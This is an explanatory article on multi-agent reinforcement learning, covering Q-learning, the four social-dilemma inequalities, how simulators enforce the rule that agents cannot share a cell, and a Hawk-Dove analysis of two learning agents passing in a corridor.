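# Cooperation and conflict among reinforcement learning agents that cannot occupy the same place

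## Learning agents in a shared world, and what makes a social dilemma

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared world. Many such worlds have an exclusion rule, which allows only one agent, or a fixed number of agents, in a place at a time. In the simplest case, two agents meet head-on in a corridor one lane wide. One of them has to yield, giving up time or position so that the other can pass. If neither yields, the result is a deadlock, in which each blocks the other and neither makes progress.

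The corridor is a simplified version of a common situation. The standard textbook, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024), lists warehouse robots, autonomous driving and automated trading among the field's applications. Two robots in a warehouse aisle, or two cars at a single-lane bridge, face the corridor problem almost exactly. Software agents face it too when they share a radio channel that carries one transmission at a time. In each case, a designer wants to know whether agents that learn to do well for themselves will also learn to let each other through.

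### One agent

At each step, an agent observes the state of its world (in a corridor, which cell it stands in), takes an action, and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes, and learning means changing the policy to get more reward over time. Later rewards count for less because each is multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that is ten steps away is worth about 0.35 now.

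*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) works through an example in which an agent moves along a corridor of three cells with a slippery floor. Each attempted step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. The only reward is 1, for entering the right-hand cell, which also ends the run. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the value V of the middle cell satisfies V = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V, so V = 0.8/0.82, or about 0.976. The left-hand cell has a lower value, about 0.857, because the reward is at least one step further away.

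An agent that does not know the probabilities cannot solve that equation, but it can estimate the answer from experience. Q-learning is the classic method. The agent keeps a table of numbers Q(s, a), each an estimate of the discounted reward that follows from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After every step, with reward r and new state s′, it corrects one entry:

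Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state. The bracket is the gap between the new evidence and the old estimate, and the step size α sets the fraction of that gap to close. Suppose every entry starts at 0 and α = 0.5. The agent moves right from the middle cell and gets through, so the entry for that move becomes 0 + 0.5 × [1 + 0 − 0] = 0.5. On the next run it moves from the left cell to the middle. This move earns no reward, but its entry rises to 0.5 × [0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0] = 0.225 because the middle cell now has a positive value. Over many runs, the value of the goal spreads back along the route to it.

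The agent also has to try actions that currently look poor, so it picks an action at random some fraction of the time. *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) reports that Q-learning provably converges to the right values if there are finitely many states and actions and α follows a suitable schedule. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network called a deep Q-network replaces it, and the proof does not cover that case.

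### Several agents, and whose reward it is

With more than one agent, the model becomes a Markov game. Garrido-Merchán describes two changes: the next state now depends on the actions of all the agents, and each agent has its own reward function. The exclusion rule is part of the first change. A step to the right on the slippery floor failed one time in five regardless of what any agent did, but in a shared corridor it fails when the other agent is in the way, so the effect of "move right" depends on that agent's policy.

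The designer chooses the reward functions separately. A shared reward gives every agent the same number, for instance one point to both whenever either gets through. Individual rewards depend on each agent's own progress. They can be exactly opposed, as in chess, but most interesting cases are what Du and colleagues call mixed-motive, with some common interest and some conflict. Their example is a football team whose players start to earn a bonus for each goal they score. Everyone still wants to win, but a player may now shoot when passing would help the team more.

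A shared reward removes the conflict of interest but does not by itself prevent deadlock. Garrido-Merchán describes a fleet of warehouse robots under a central scheduler that observes everything and issues every move, which makes it a single-agent problem with a very large set of actions. If the network fails and each robot has only its own sensors, the robots have to settle on the same joint plan themselves, even though several may be equally good. In the corridor, "you wait and I go" is as good for the team as the reverse, but two robots that choose separately may both wait or both go. A shared reward also makes it harder for agents to learn which actions helped. As Du and colleagues explain, a single team score does not show which agent earned it, so an agent that contributed nothing gets the same reinforcement as one that did the work.

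### Independent learning

The simplest way to train several agents is independent learning. Each agent runs a single-agent method such as Q-learning on its own experience and treats the others as part of the environment.

If the other agents' policies stay fixed, Garrido-Merchán shows, the remaining agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem. For example, if the slippery floor is replaced with a second agent that steps in front of the goal at random, one step in five, the learner's problem stays the same and the middle cell is still worth 0.976. But if the second agent also learns, and comes to block half of the time, the first agent's expected return from that cell falls to 0.5/0.55, or about 0.91, even though its policy is still to move right at every step. The return falls to 0.53 if the second agent blocks nine steps in ten, and to zero if it never moves away.

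This is called non-stationarity, and it voids the convergence guarantee of single-agent learning, as *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) sets out formally. It also causes a practical problem for deep Q-learning, which stores past experience and trains on it again. When every agent is learning, the stored steps reflect policies the agent's partners no longer use.

Independent learners can also do poorly when their interests coincide completely. Garrido-Merchán gives an example in which two agents share a reward and each choose one of three actions. They earn 10 if both choose the first, 6 if both choose the second and 4 if both choose the third. Mixing the first with the second gives them −20, and any other mismatch gives 0. Against a partner that is still exploring at random, the first action averages (10 − 20 + 0)/3, or −3.33, while the third averages 1.33.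 Both learners therefore drift to the third action and earn 4 instead of 10.

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, defend independent learning as a descriptive method. They wanted to find out which social effects emerge under a given learning rule, not to prescribe how anyone should play. On this view, an environment that shifts because others are learning is a realistic feature of the model. They call independence a kind of bounded rationality, since no agent reasons about how the others learn. That defence seems fair, but the agents' behaviour depends on both the game and the learning rule, so it cannot be read as what the game alone would produce.

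### The four inequalities

A social dilemma is a situation in which mutual cooperation is best for the group but individuals have reason to defect. In the simplest version two players each choose once, to cooperate or to defect. Four payoffs describe everything that can happen. R is the reward each gets when both cooperate, and P the punishment each gets when both defect. When only one defects, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. The game is a social dilemma, in the formulation that Leibo and colleagues adopt, when all four of these conditions hold:

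1. R > P: mutual cooperation pays more than mutual defection.
2. R > S: mutual cooperation pays more than cooperating with a defector.
3. 2R > T + S: mutual cooperation pays more than taking turns at exploiting each other.
4. T > R, or P > S, or both.

The two halves of the last condition have names. T > R is greed: defecting against a cooperator pays more than joining in. P > S is fear: against a defector, it pays more to defect as well. The names refer to payoffs only and imply nothing about feelings. Leibo and colleagues give three standard games, with the first player's payoff listed first:

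| First player, second player | Payoffs | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | R, R | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Cooperate, defect | S, T | 0, 4 | 1, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Defect, cooperate | T, S | 4, 0 | 4, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Defect, defect | P, P | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In Chicken, R = 3, P = 0, S = 1 and T = 4. The first condition holds because 3 > 0, the second because 3 > 1, and the third because 2R is 6, which is greater than T + S, which is 5. The fourth condition requires at least one of greed and fear. Chicken has greed, since 4 > 3, but not fear, since 0 < 1, so it is a social dilemma driven by greed alone. Stag Hunt has fear without greed, and the Prisoner's Dilemma has both.

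These differences change a player's best choice. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. In Chicken, a player does better by choosing the opposite of what the other chooses, and in Stag Hunt by choosing the same. Two agents meeting in a corridor resembles Chicken, because pushing on is better only if the other agent yields, but whether the payoffs fit depends on how much waiting and colliding reduce each agent's reward.

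Repetition can make cooperation self-enforcing in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two players meet repeatedly, and each cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. With discount factor γ, steady cooperation is worth 3/(1 − γ). A player who defects gets 4 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth 4 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is at least as good once γ reaches 1/3. Garrido-Merchán does this calculation with a temptation of 5, gets a threshold of 1/2, and concludes that the discount factor in an experiment's configuration file can decide whether cooperation is self-enforcing. Memory can also decide this, because a policy that retains nothing of past rounds cannot punish a defection.

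### From single choices to whole policies

A meeting in a corridor takes many steps, and no single step is cooperative in itself. Moving back one cell may make room for the other agent, or it may block a side exit that the other agent needs. Leibo and colleagues therefore apply the words "cooperate" and "defect" to whole policies. They also note that the one-shot matrix omits degrees of cooperation, each agent's partial view of the world, and its ability to observe some of what the other has begun to do before committing itself. In a narrow corridor, one of their examples, standing aside for a partner (cooperation) and blocking a rival (defection) both require coordination, and a payoff table does not show how hard either is to learn.

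Their replacement, the sequential social dilemma, consists of a Markov game and two non-overlapping sets of policies, one that counts as cooperative and one that counts as defecting. R, P, S and T keep their meanings but now stand for long-run discounted reward. T, for example, is what an agent receives when it follows a defecting policy and its partner follows a cooperative one. The game is a sequential social dilemma if there are states from which the four payoffs satisfy the four inequalities.

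To apply the definition, a researcher first has to sort the agents' learned policies into cooperative and defecting ones. One way is to choose a measure of behaviour, such as aggressiveness, and set two cut-offs. Policies below the lower cut-off count as cooperative, those above the upper one as defecting, and those in between as neither. Where agents draw on a common stock, the measure can be the rate of harvesting. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) treats policies that aim for the sustainable level as cooperative and those that exceed it on average as defecting. Leibo and colleagues instead sorted the policies in their two games, Gathering and Wolfpack, by whether the training conditions had produced cooperation or defection.

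Next the researcher draws a policy for each player, has the policies play each other for an episode, and enters the rewards in the matching cell of a two-by-two table. Repeating this until the averages settle produces the empirical payoff matrix. Suppose the result is R = 30, P = 12, S = 5 and T = 38. Then R exceeds both P and S, and 2R (60) exceeds T + S (43). Greed (T > R) and fear (P > S) are both present, so the long game has the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

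Garrido-Merchán describes the dilemma as "not assumed but measured". This is an advantage, but the measurement covers only the policies that went into it. Other cut-offs or longer training could yield a different matrix for the same world. Very different games can also reduce to the same matrix of four numbers.

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) uses a looser test, counting a Markov game as a social dilemma whenever its price of anarchy exceeds 1. The price of anarchy is usually the best achievable total reward divided by the total at the worst equilibrium, where an equilibrium is a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing its policy alone. The three-action game above would qualify, with a price of anarchy of 10/4, even though its two agents have identical interests. This is a serious drawback for agents that get in each other's way,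 because the test would not distinguish a deadlock between agents that merely failed to coordinate from one between agents that each gain by holding out. The four inequalities distinguish these cases better.

The original definition assumes two agents with symmetrical payoffs, but in a corridor one agent is often closer to the exit. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, give each agent its own R, P, S and T and require the conditions to hold for both. In their example, two prisoners face the usual dilemma, but one has a prior conviction that adds five years to every sentence. That prisoner's best outcome, five years, is worse than the other's worst, three years, yet each still gains by defecting.

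For larger groups, *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compares the average payoff of cooperators with that of defectors as the number of cooperators changes. A plot of the two curves is called a Schelling diagram. Fear means that defectors earn more when there are few cooperators, and greed means that they earn more when there are many. Training is no longer the only way to get the two kinds of policy, since *OpenSocialJax* (2026) gets both from one language model by changing only the role assigned in the prompt. *SocialJax* lists no condition equivalent to 2R > T + S, so a game in which agents do best by taking turns exploiting one another can meet the many-player conditions but fail the two-player ones.

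## How the rule against sharing a place is built into a simulated world

Agents in a simulated world are solid only if someone programs them to be. The designer decides whether two agents can stand in one cell and what happens when they try, and this choice affects what the agents learn. Stern, Sturtevant and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, observe that papers on moving many agents without collisions make different assumptions about these rules, sometimes without stating them, which makes their results hard to compare.

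### What an agent can learn from a collision

Under hard exclusion, an agent that tries to move into an occupied place stays where it was. The failed move usually carries no reward or penalty, so the agent only loses a step. Suppose a Q-learning agent's best action is to move right, with an estimate of 0.8, and the cell on the right is occupied. With γ = 0.9 and a step size of 0.5, the estimate becomes 0.8 + 0.5 × [0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.8] = 0.76. Each further failure lowers it by another 5%. The agent can learn that this route is slow, but it can learn that another agent is the reason only if its observations show that agent. It also has little reason to wait, because waiting and a failed move both leave it in the same cell, and trying to move succeeds if the other agent leaves.

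Some worlds remove even this signal. In *Laser Learning Environment* (2024), a grid world for tasks that need close teamwork, an agent's available actions never include a step onto an occupied tile. A move can fail only when two agents choose the same empty tile at the same time, in which case both stay where they are.

Under soft exclusion, agents can occupy the same place but are penalised for it. *Actor-Critic Algorithms for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Diddigi, Reddy and colleagues, 2019) places two agents on a 4 × 4 grid and applies a penalty of 1 when they enter the same cell. Because the penalty is for the overlap itself, agents can learn directly to avoid overlapping. They can also learn to overlap when going around would be worse. If every step carries a penalty of 1 and going around another agent takes two extra steps, an agent that minimises its total penalty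 will walk straight through whenever the overlap penalty is below 2. A strict deadlock cannot occur, because an agent can always get past by accepting the penalty.

Diddigi and colleagues let the price adjust. They set a limit on the expected total penalty and had the agents minimise their ordinary cost plus λ times the penalty. The multiplier λ changes slowly during training:

λ ← max(0, λ + b × (expected penalty − limit))

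Here b is a small step size. λ and the penalty for overlapping rise while the agents overlap more than the limit allows, and fall once they overlap less. With limits of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, the agents reached their target from every starting point within ten steps. Ten steps is a loose standard, since no cell on the grid is more than five moves from the target. The experiment also depended on the exclusion being soft. Both agents had the same target cell and stayed there on arrival, so the second could never have finished if each cell had held only one agent.

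A collision can also end the episode, as it does in gym-collision-avoidance, a simulator for agents that steer around one another. A crashed agent loses all the reward it could still have earned, which gives it a strong reason to keep its distance. But it never experiences what comes after a collision, so it cannot learn to back out of a jam. If the only reward is a penalty for every step, an early crash also reduces the agent's total penalty, so the designer has to make the penalty for crashing larger than the penalty for finishing the journey. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) does this in a game called Brittle Bridge. Two agents may share any tile, but if both stay on the five-tile bridge for more than one consecutive turn, it collapses and the episode ends. The penalty is 1 for each turn and 1,000 for a collapse.

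### Cell conflicts and swap conflicts

Multi-agent path finding is the problem of finding collision-free paths for a fleet of agents, as Zahrádka, Kulich and colleagues (2026) define it in *42+ Flavors of Multi-Agent Path Finding*. Its literature has the most exact definitions of what counts as a collision. Stern and colleagues write π_i[x] for the location of agent i after x steps. Two of their definitions matter most here:

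- A cell conflict (their term is vertex conflict) occurs when two agents are in one place at the same time: π_i[x] = π_j[x].
- A swap conflict occurs when two agents trade places in a single step: π_i[x+1] = π_j[x] and π_j[x+1] = π_i[x].

When two agents in adjacent cells swap places, each cell still holds one agent at every whole time step, so a program that only counts occupants will let two agents in a corridor pass through each other. A head-on deadlock can occur only if the designer also forbids swaps. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) accordingly singles out the swap as the conflict that can lead to deadlock. Papers define "edge conflict" differently. Stern and colleagues use it for two agents that travel the same edge in the same direction, while *An Analysis of Constraint-Based Multi-Agent Pathfinding Algorithms* (2025)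 uses it for travel in either direction, which includes swaps.

Designers must also decide whether an agent may enter a cell that another agent is just leaving, which Stern and colleagues call a following conflict. Most search-based path-finding work allows it, while work that treats agents like pebbles on a board does not. Ten agents in single file can all advance at once if following is allowed. Otherwise, only the front agent can move at first, and the tenth has to wait nine steps for a gap to reach it. Forbidding following also rules out swaps, since each agent in a swap enters the cell the other is leaving. *Laser Learning Environment* prevents both with this rule.

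### Who gets a contested cell

For example, suppose a corridor has three cells, with agent 1 on the left, agent 2 on the right and the middle cell empty. The first agent to enter the middle earns a reward of 1, and the run ends. Each agent can push toward the middle or wait. If only one pushes, it gets the reward under any collision rule. If both push, the program has to break the tie.

POGEMA's *Collision Systems*, part of the documentation of a grid simulator for path finding, describes two ways to handle agents that try to enter the same cell. In one mode neither agent moves, and in the default mode only the agent with the higher index moves. A third mode, called "soft", lets agents overlap freely, so it is soft exclusion only if the designer adds a penalty. In *Fluid-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sharma, Precup and Perkins (2026) reverse POGEMA's default order by processing agents by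 ascending number, so agent 1 moves first. A coin toss could also decide which agent moves.

| When both agents push | Agent 1 earns | Agent 2 earns |
|---|---|---|
| Neither moves | 0 for now | 0 for now |
| Lower number moves | 1 | 0 |
| Higher number moves | 0 | 1 |
| Coin toss | 0.5 on average | 0.5 on average |

When the simulation processes agents in a fixed order, two agents with identical policies get completely different returns. The order causes the difference, but someone who saw only the returns might conclude that agent 1 had learned to dominate agent 2. The rule for ties also affects whether an agent has reason to wait. If neither agent moves after a tie, two agents that both push get nothing, so they need some arrangement in which one waits. If a coin toss decides who moves, pushing yields 0.5 on average against an agent that pushes and 1 against one that waits, so neither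 has any reason to wait.

A coin toss is fair on average but can produce a lasting advantage when the agents are learning. Suppose both are Q-learners whose estimates start at 0, and a failed push brings a penalty of 0.1. If agent 1 wins the first toss and the step size is 0.5, its estimate for pushing rises to 0.5, while agent 2's falls to −0.05. Both agents' estimates for waiting remain at 0. Agent 1 now prefers to push, while agent 2 prefers to wait and will push again only when it explores. Without the penalty, agent 2's estimate for pushing would have stayed at 0, and it would have kept pushing about half the time until it won a toss.

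Processing order also matters when one agent follows another. Sharma and colleagues' programs check each agent's target cell in turn and move the agent if the cell is empty. If agent 1 is in the middle cell with agent 2 behind it, and both try to move right, agent 1 moves first and agent 2 can then enter the middle cell. If their positions are swapped, agent 1 stays where it is because the program checks its target cell before agent 2 has left. A low number therefore helps an agent in a race for an empty cell but hurts it when it follows a higher-numbered agent.

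### Places with room for two

A place can also hold more than one agent, up to a limit. Agents can then enter until it is full, so a learner needs to observe how many are inside. If it can see only that the place is occupied, the same move in what looks like the same situation will sometimes work and sometimes fail.

Narrow Tunnel, another game by Hayler and colleagues, mixes the two capacities. Two agents start at opposite ends of a row of five tiles and have to exchange positions. The middle tile is narrow and holds one agent, while the other four are wide and hold two. If both agents try to enter the narrow tile, neither moves. They also cannot swap places if either is on the narrow tile. An agent alone could cross in four turns. With two agents, one has to stop on the wide tile next to the narrow one while its partner comes through. It cannot start across as its partner leaves the narrow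 tile, because that would be a swap, so it waits two turns and the exchange takes six. Each turn carries a joint penalty of 1, so both agents benefit if one waits, but the rules don't specify which. Hayler and colleagues built the game to test how language models handle this problem with an unfamiliar partner.

Agents in PuddleBridge can help each other by sharing a cell. Sharma and colleagues designed this 8 × 8 grid for a setting in which agents can create more agents. A wall separates the starting cell from the goal. In some episodes a gate in the wall is open and a single agent can walk through. In the others the only route leads across puddles. A land cell holds one agent, and a puddle holds two. When a second agent enters a puddle, it stands on top of the first. The bottom agent then cannot move, but the top agent can step into another puddle. An agent alone in a puddle cannot do this,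 so crossing the water requires a partner underneath.

The episode ends when any agent reaches the goal, and all living agents split a reward of 10, so the bottom agent gets its share without arriving. Creating an agent incurs a penalty of 1, and each agent incurs a penalty of 0.1 per step. A lone agent that reaches the goal in n steps receives 10 − 0.1n, while a pair receives about 9 − 0.2n between them. The agents learned to cross alone when the gate was open and to create a helper when it was closed. Exclusion still applies, since a third agent cannot enter a full puddle. But the agents probably let others stand on them more because of the shared reward than because of the capacity rule, since the bottom position would be a bad one to take if only the agent that arrived were rewarded.

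Continuous space has no cells, so the simulator checks whether agents' bodies overlap. Some simulators push touching bodies apart with a repulsive force. Others cancel only the part of a movement that points into the other body, so an agent that presses diagonally against another slides along its side, while one that presses head-on stops. This gives a learner more information than a failed step on a grid, because a slight turn to one side produces slight progress. Stern and colleagues point out that an agent with volume may also keep others out of neighbouring positions. *An Analysis of Constraint-Based Multi-Agent Pathfinding Algorithms* handles robots with volume by testing for overlap at each grid position and halfway between positions, where two robots trying to swap would meet.

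### When avatars meet in DeepMind Lab2D and Melting Pot

DeepMind's Melting Pot is a suite of more than 50 multi-agent games, many of them social dilemmas. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) lists the rules that all the games share, including what agents see and how they move, but not what happens when two avatars (the agents' bodies) meet.

The game engine enforces the rule. *DeepMind Lab2D* (Beattie, Köppe and colleagues, 2020) describes a grid made of layers, where each position has an x-coordinate, a y-coordinate and a layer, and holds at most one piece. Pieces on different layers can share a cell, and when they do, the engine triggers a contact event that a game can use, for instance, to give a reward. Melting Pot's tutorial for building a new game puts avatars and walls on the same layer, called "upperPhysical", and explains that this is why walls stop avatars.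 Apples go on a lower layer so that avatars can walk onto them.

Two avatars on the same layer must therefore block each other exactly as a wall blocks them both. By default, they cannot share a cell, and bumping into someone carries no penalty. Beattie and colleagues do not specify which avatar gets an empty cell when two try to enter it, so we cannot tell from the paper alone whether the tie-break is fair. Other frameworks make the rule about sharing a cell more explicit. In Abmarl's *GridWorld Simulation Framework*, for example, the designer lists which types of agent may overlap.

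### Delay and depletion

When agents cannot share a place, one agent can harm others by blocking their way, and its own reward may not reflect that harm. Suppose every agent loses 0.1 per step until it reaches its goal, and five agents are waiting at a doorway. The agent in the doorway can collect a reward of 0.2 by staying for one more step. After the step penalty it gains 0.1, while the five waiting agents lose 0.5 in total. An agent that learns only from its own reward will stay, because the others' loss does not affect that reward. Economists call this kind of harm an externality.

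In the standard version of path finding, agents stay on the grid after reaching their goals and, according to POGEMA's documentation, can still block others. An agent rewarded only for its own arrival gains nothing by stepping aside. POGEMA counts such an episode as a success only if all agents are on their goals at once. If the designer also rewards that success, agents that arrive early have a reason to help the rest. Another solution is to remove agents from the grid when they arrive.

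Soft exclusion makes an occupant account for some of the harm it causes, because it is also penalized when another agent enters its cell. But the penalty applies only when agents overlap, so the occupant receives none while another agent waits outside, however long the wait.

In interference, one agent harms another by occupying a place while the other needs it. If an agent blocks a doorway, for example, the doorway is usable again as soon as the agent moves. In depletion, an agent harms others by using up a resource, and the agents do not have to meet. In the Melting Pot tutorial, an eaten apple grows back with a probability per frame of 0.1 times the number of apples next to it, so an apple with no neighbours cannot grow back. An agent that eats a whole patch therefore destroys it for any agent that comes later.

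Agents can block one another and can also deplete the apples, and either effect could occur without the other. The tutorial's world has both, so a fall in the harvest when more agents arrive could come from either. A designer could separate them by giving each avatar its own layer. This would remove the blocking and leave the regrowth rule unchanged, although the program would still need a tie-break for two avatars that reached the same apple at once.

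## Two agents that must pass each other

Two agents that only have to pass each other can get in each other's way, but they have no shared resource to deplete. Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025), in *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves*, trained two such agents on the same task. One learned to go straight to its goal, and the other learned to go around the first agent.

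### The crossing experiment

The world is a 64 × 64 grid. Each agent starts on one edge and must reach the opposite edge. In one version the agents start face to face, and in the other their paths cross at right angles. An agent earns a reward only when it reaches its target edge. It gets a large penalty for hitting the other agent or leaving the grid on the wrong side, and a small penalty for every frame until it arrives. A collision also ends the episode.

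Both agents use deep Q-networks. Each receives images of its own position, the other agent's position and the edge it must reach. Reddi and Vinnicombe stack several recent frames so that the network can detect movement.

In the head-on version, one agent learned to cross in a straight line while the other stepped out of the way before crossing. In the right-angle version, one agent again went straight and the other waited for it to pass. The starting positions are symmetrical, so neither agent has an advantage. Reddi and Vinnicombe attribute the roles to which agent finds the reward first. That agent refines its rough route into a straight line, which keeps its time penalties low. The other then has to learn while its rival is already crossing in a straight line, and its best option is to keep clear.

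This is plausible, but the paper is short and gives no reward values, number of training runs, collision rates or learning curves to check it with. A reader can't tell whether every pair ended up with unequal roles, or how often the agent that found the reward first became the one that goes straight. It is also unclear whether the agents learned separately. The paper's equations give each agent its own parameters and learning rate, but in the abstract of a revised version from September 2025, Reddi writes that one neural network controls both. Early luck could lead the agents into different roles if each had its own network, but if they shared one, both would act on the same learned values, and their roles would have to follow from what each one sees, such as the edge it starts from.

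An earlier experiment supports part of the explanation. In *The Sidewalk Problem* (Isele and Fujimura, 2018), two agents approached each other on a narrow grid. The learner received a reward of 0.5 for reaching its goal, a penalty of 0.5 for a collision, a penalty of 0.01 per step and a further penalty for straying from the centre line. Its partner was a program that did not learn. The program recomputed its shortest path at every step, with a penalty for cells near the learner. The learner tended to head straight for its goal and leave the partner to adjust. An agent whose partner has a fixed behaviour, in this case giving way, therefore learns the role that complements it.

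### The payoffs of passing

Reddi and Vinnicombe reduce the problem to two strategies, going straight and avoiding, and three rewards. An agent earns the most for going straight past an agent that avoids, less for avoiding, and the least for a collision. For example, the rewards could be 10, 7 and −20, with avoiding earning 7 whatever the other agent does.

| Agent 1, agent 2 | Agent 1 earns | Agent 2 earns | Total |
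|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, yield | 10 | 7 | 17 |
| Yield, straight | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| Yield, yield | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| Straight, straight | −20 | −20 | −40 |

If agent 1 goes straight and agent 2 yields, neither gains by changing its strategy alone. Agent 1's payoff would drop from 10 to 7, and agent 2's from 7 to −20. The same is true with the roles reversed, so there are two pure equilibria, each with a total payoff of 17.

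The game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which both agents choose at random. Suppose agent 2 goes straight with probability p. Agent 1 then earns an average of 10(1 − p) − 20p, or 10 − 30p, by going straight, and 7 by yielding. These are equal when p = 0.1. If both agents go straight one time in ten, each earns 7 on average, for a total of 14, which is no better than if both always yielded. In 100 crossings, they would on average collide once, pass with one going straight 18 times, and both yield 81 times.

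Learning tends to move the agents away from this equilibrium. If agent 2 goes straight 12% of the time instead of 10%, going straight is worth only 6.4 to agent 1, so agent 1 yields more often. Going straight then becomes more rewarding for agent 2, which does it more often and gives agent 1 even more reason to yield. A small difference grows until one agent nearly always goes straight and the other nearly always yields.

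Kianercy and Galstyan (2011), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, prove a version of this for two Q-learners. Their agents choose each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/T), where the temperature T sets how much they explore. When T is low, learning can come to rest at three points, but only the two with unequal roles are stable. Above a critical temperature, only one resting point remains, where both agents behave alike if the game is symmetrical.

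With the numbers above, their equations give a critical temperature of about 6.1. At T = 1, one agent goes straight about 95% of the time and the other almost never does. Just above 6.1, both go straight about 29% of the time, but they explore so much that they would choose a certain reward of 10 over a certain reward of 7 only 62% of the time. Training usually reduces exploration well below that level, so one should expect unequal roles.

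### The Hawk-Dove game

Reddi and Vinnicombe compare their result to the Hawk-Dove game, which John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973 to study fights between animals. A hawk fights for a resource and a dove backs down. De Beule (2012), in *Overcoming the Tragedy of the Commune in the Hawk-Dove game*, writes r for the value of the resource and c for the cost of fighting. If we leave out a constant that De Beule adds to every payoff, two hawks get (r − c)/2 each, two doves get r/2 each, and a hawk that meets a dove gets r while the dove gets nothing. When c is larger than r, this is a form of Chicken.

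The tendency toward unequal roles in this game doesn't depend on Q-learning. Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber (2021), in *Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games*, review a standard result for games in which agents from one population, such as buyers, repeatedly meet agents from another, such as sellers. If the action with the higher payoff always becomes more common within each population, one population ends up all hawks and the other all doves from almost any starting point. Two experiments with people support this result, though the participants could see the exact payoff of each action. Arigapudi and colleagues also prove that if some agents judge by only a few past encounters, both populations can instead settle on a mixture in which hawks often meet. Agents that train on many thousands of crossings are probably closer to the standard case.

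The result requires two separate populations, or two agents that can tell their roles apart. De Beule shows that in a single population whose members cannot tell who should yield, hawks and doves invade each other until the fraction of hawks is r/c. Two copies of one policy that observe the same thing also cannot tell who should yield. With the passing payoffs above, their best policy is to go straight 5% of the time, which gives a total of 14.15 instead of 17.

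### When passing is a social dilemma

In the four inequalities, yielding counts as cooperation and going straight as defection, so the payoffs above give R = 7, S = 7, T = 10 and P = −20. There is greed, since T > R, but the game is not a social dilemma. R is not greater than S, and 2R (14) is less than T + S (17) because one agent's detour is unnecessary when both yield.

The answer changes if avoiding a collision takes less effort when both agents help. Two people on a narrow pavement can each turn a shoulder, while one person acting alone would have to step into the road. Suppose each agent gets 9 when both yield. Now R exceeds both P and S, and 2R (18) exceeds T + S (17), so the pair gets more when both yield than when they take unequal roles. There is greed but no fear, which makes the game Chicken. Reddi and Vinnicombe had thought it natural to expect a symmetrical solution like this,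 but it may not have been available on their grid, where an agent can't move half a cell to the side.

In a corridor one lane wide, mutual yielding can be much worse. If both agents wait at the ends for the other to come through, they deadlock and each gets 0. Then R = 0 is lower than S = 7, so the second and third inequalities both fail. This is a coordination problem, because each agent would prefer to go while the other yields, but yielding to an agent that goes is still better than a deadlock.

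| Payoff to each if both yield | Social dilemma? | Chance of going straight at the mixed equilibrium | Total at the mixed equilibrium | Total with unequal roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | No | 10% | 14 | 17 |
| 9 | Yes (Chicken) | 3.6% | 17.9 | 17 |
| 0 | No | 27% | 3.8 | 17 |

In the deadlock version, agents at the mixed equilibrium both yield in 53% of encounters. They wait at opposite ends of a corridor because both have given way, though an observer might think each is holding out for the better role. Under hard exclusion, the outcome looks the same when both push, so a researcher has to look at the agents' actions as well as their positions to tell the two cases apart. Another test is to give both agents the total reward. If they still get stuck, a conflict of interest cannot be the reason.

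In the standard Hawk-Dove game, two doves share r, and a hawk and a dove also get r between them, so 2R equals T + S and the third inequality just fails. Calling two agents a hawk and a dove therefore does not establish that they face a social dilemma.

### Taking turns

If two agents meet repeatedly, they could take turns going first. With the original numbers, each would average 8.5 per crossing, and the total would still be 17. No punishment is needed to sustain this, because at each crossing the agent whose turn it is does best by going and the other does best by yielding. However, the agents need memory or some other signal of whose turn it is. Reddi and Vinnicombe's agents observe only recent frames, so once they stop exploring, they will do the same thing every time they start from the same positions.

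People can learn to take turns. *The Coordination Gap* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Hawkins and Goldstone called the Battle of the Exes, in which two players choose between a larger and a smaller prize and get nothing if they choose the same one. Turn-taking was much more common when the players could watch each other move toward a prize before committing, and some pairs alternated almost perfectly. Agents that approach each other in a corridor can also see each other's movements before they commit.

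Independent Q-learners did worse in Papadopoulos and colleagues' own game, in which agents race for a single prize. An agent that arrives alone gets 100, and if all the agents arrive together they get nothing. The main score measures how regularly the wins rotate, where 1 is perfect. Two Q-learners that could observe who had won the previous race scored 0.32, compared with 0.49 for agents that moved at random. With ten learners, the rotation was only as good as if about two agents had taken turns and the rest had never won.

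Ordinary measures of fairness don't detect this failure. The random pair scored 0.97 on fairness because each agent won about equally often. If one agent wins five races in a row and the other wins the next five, their totals are equal even though each lost five in a row.

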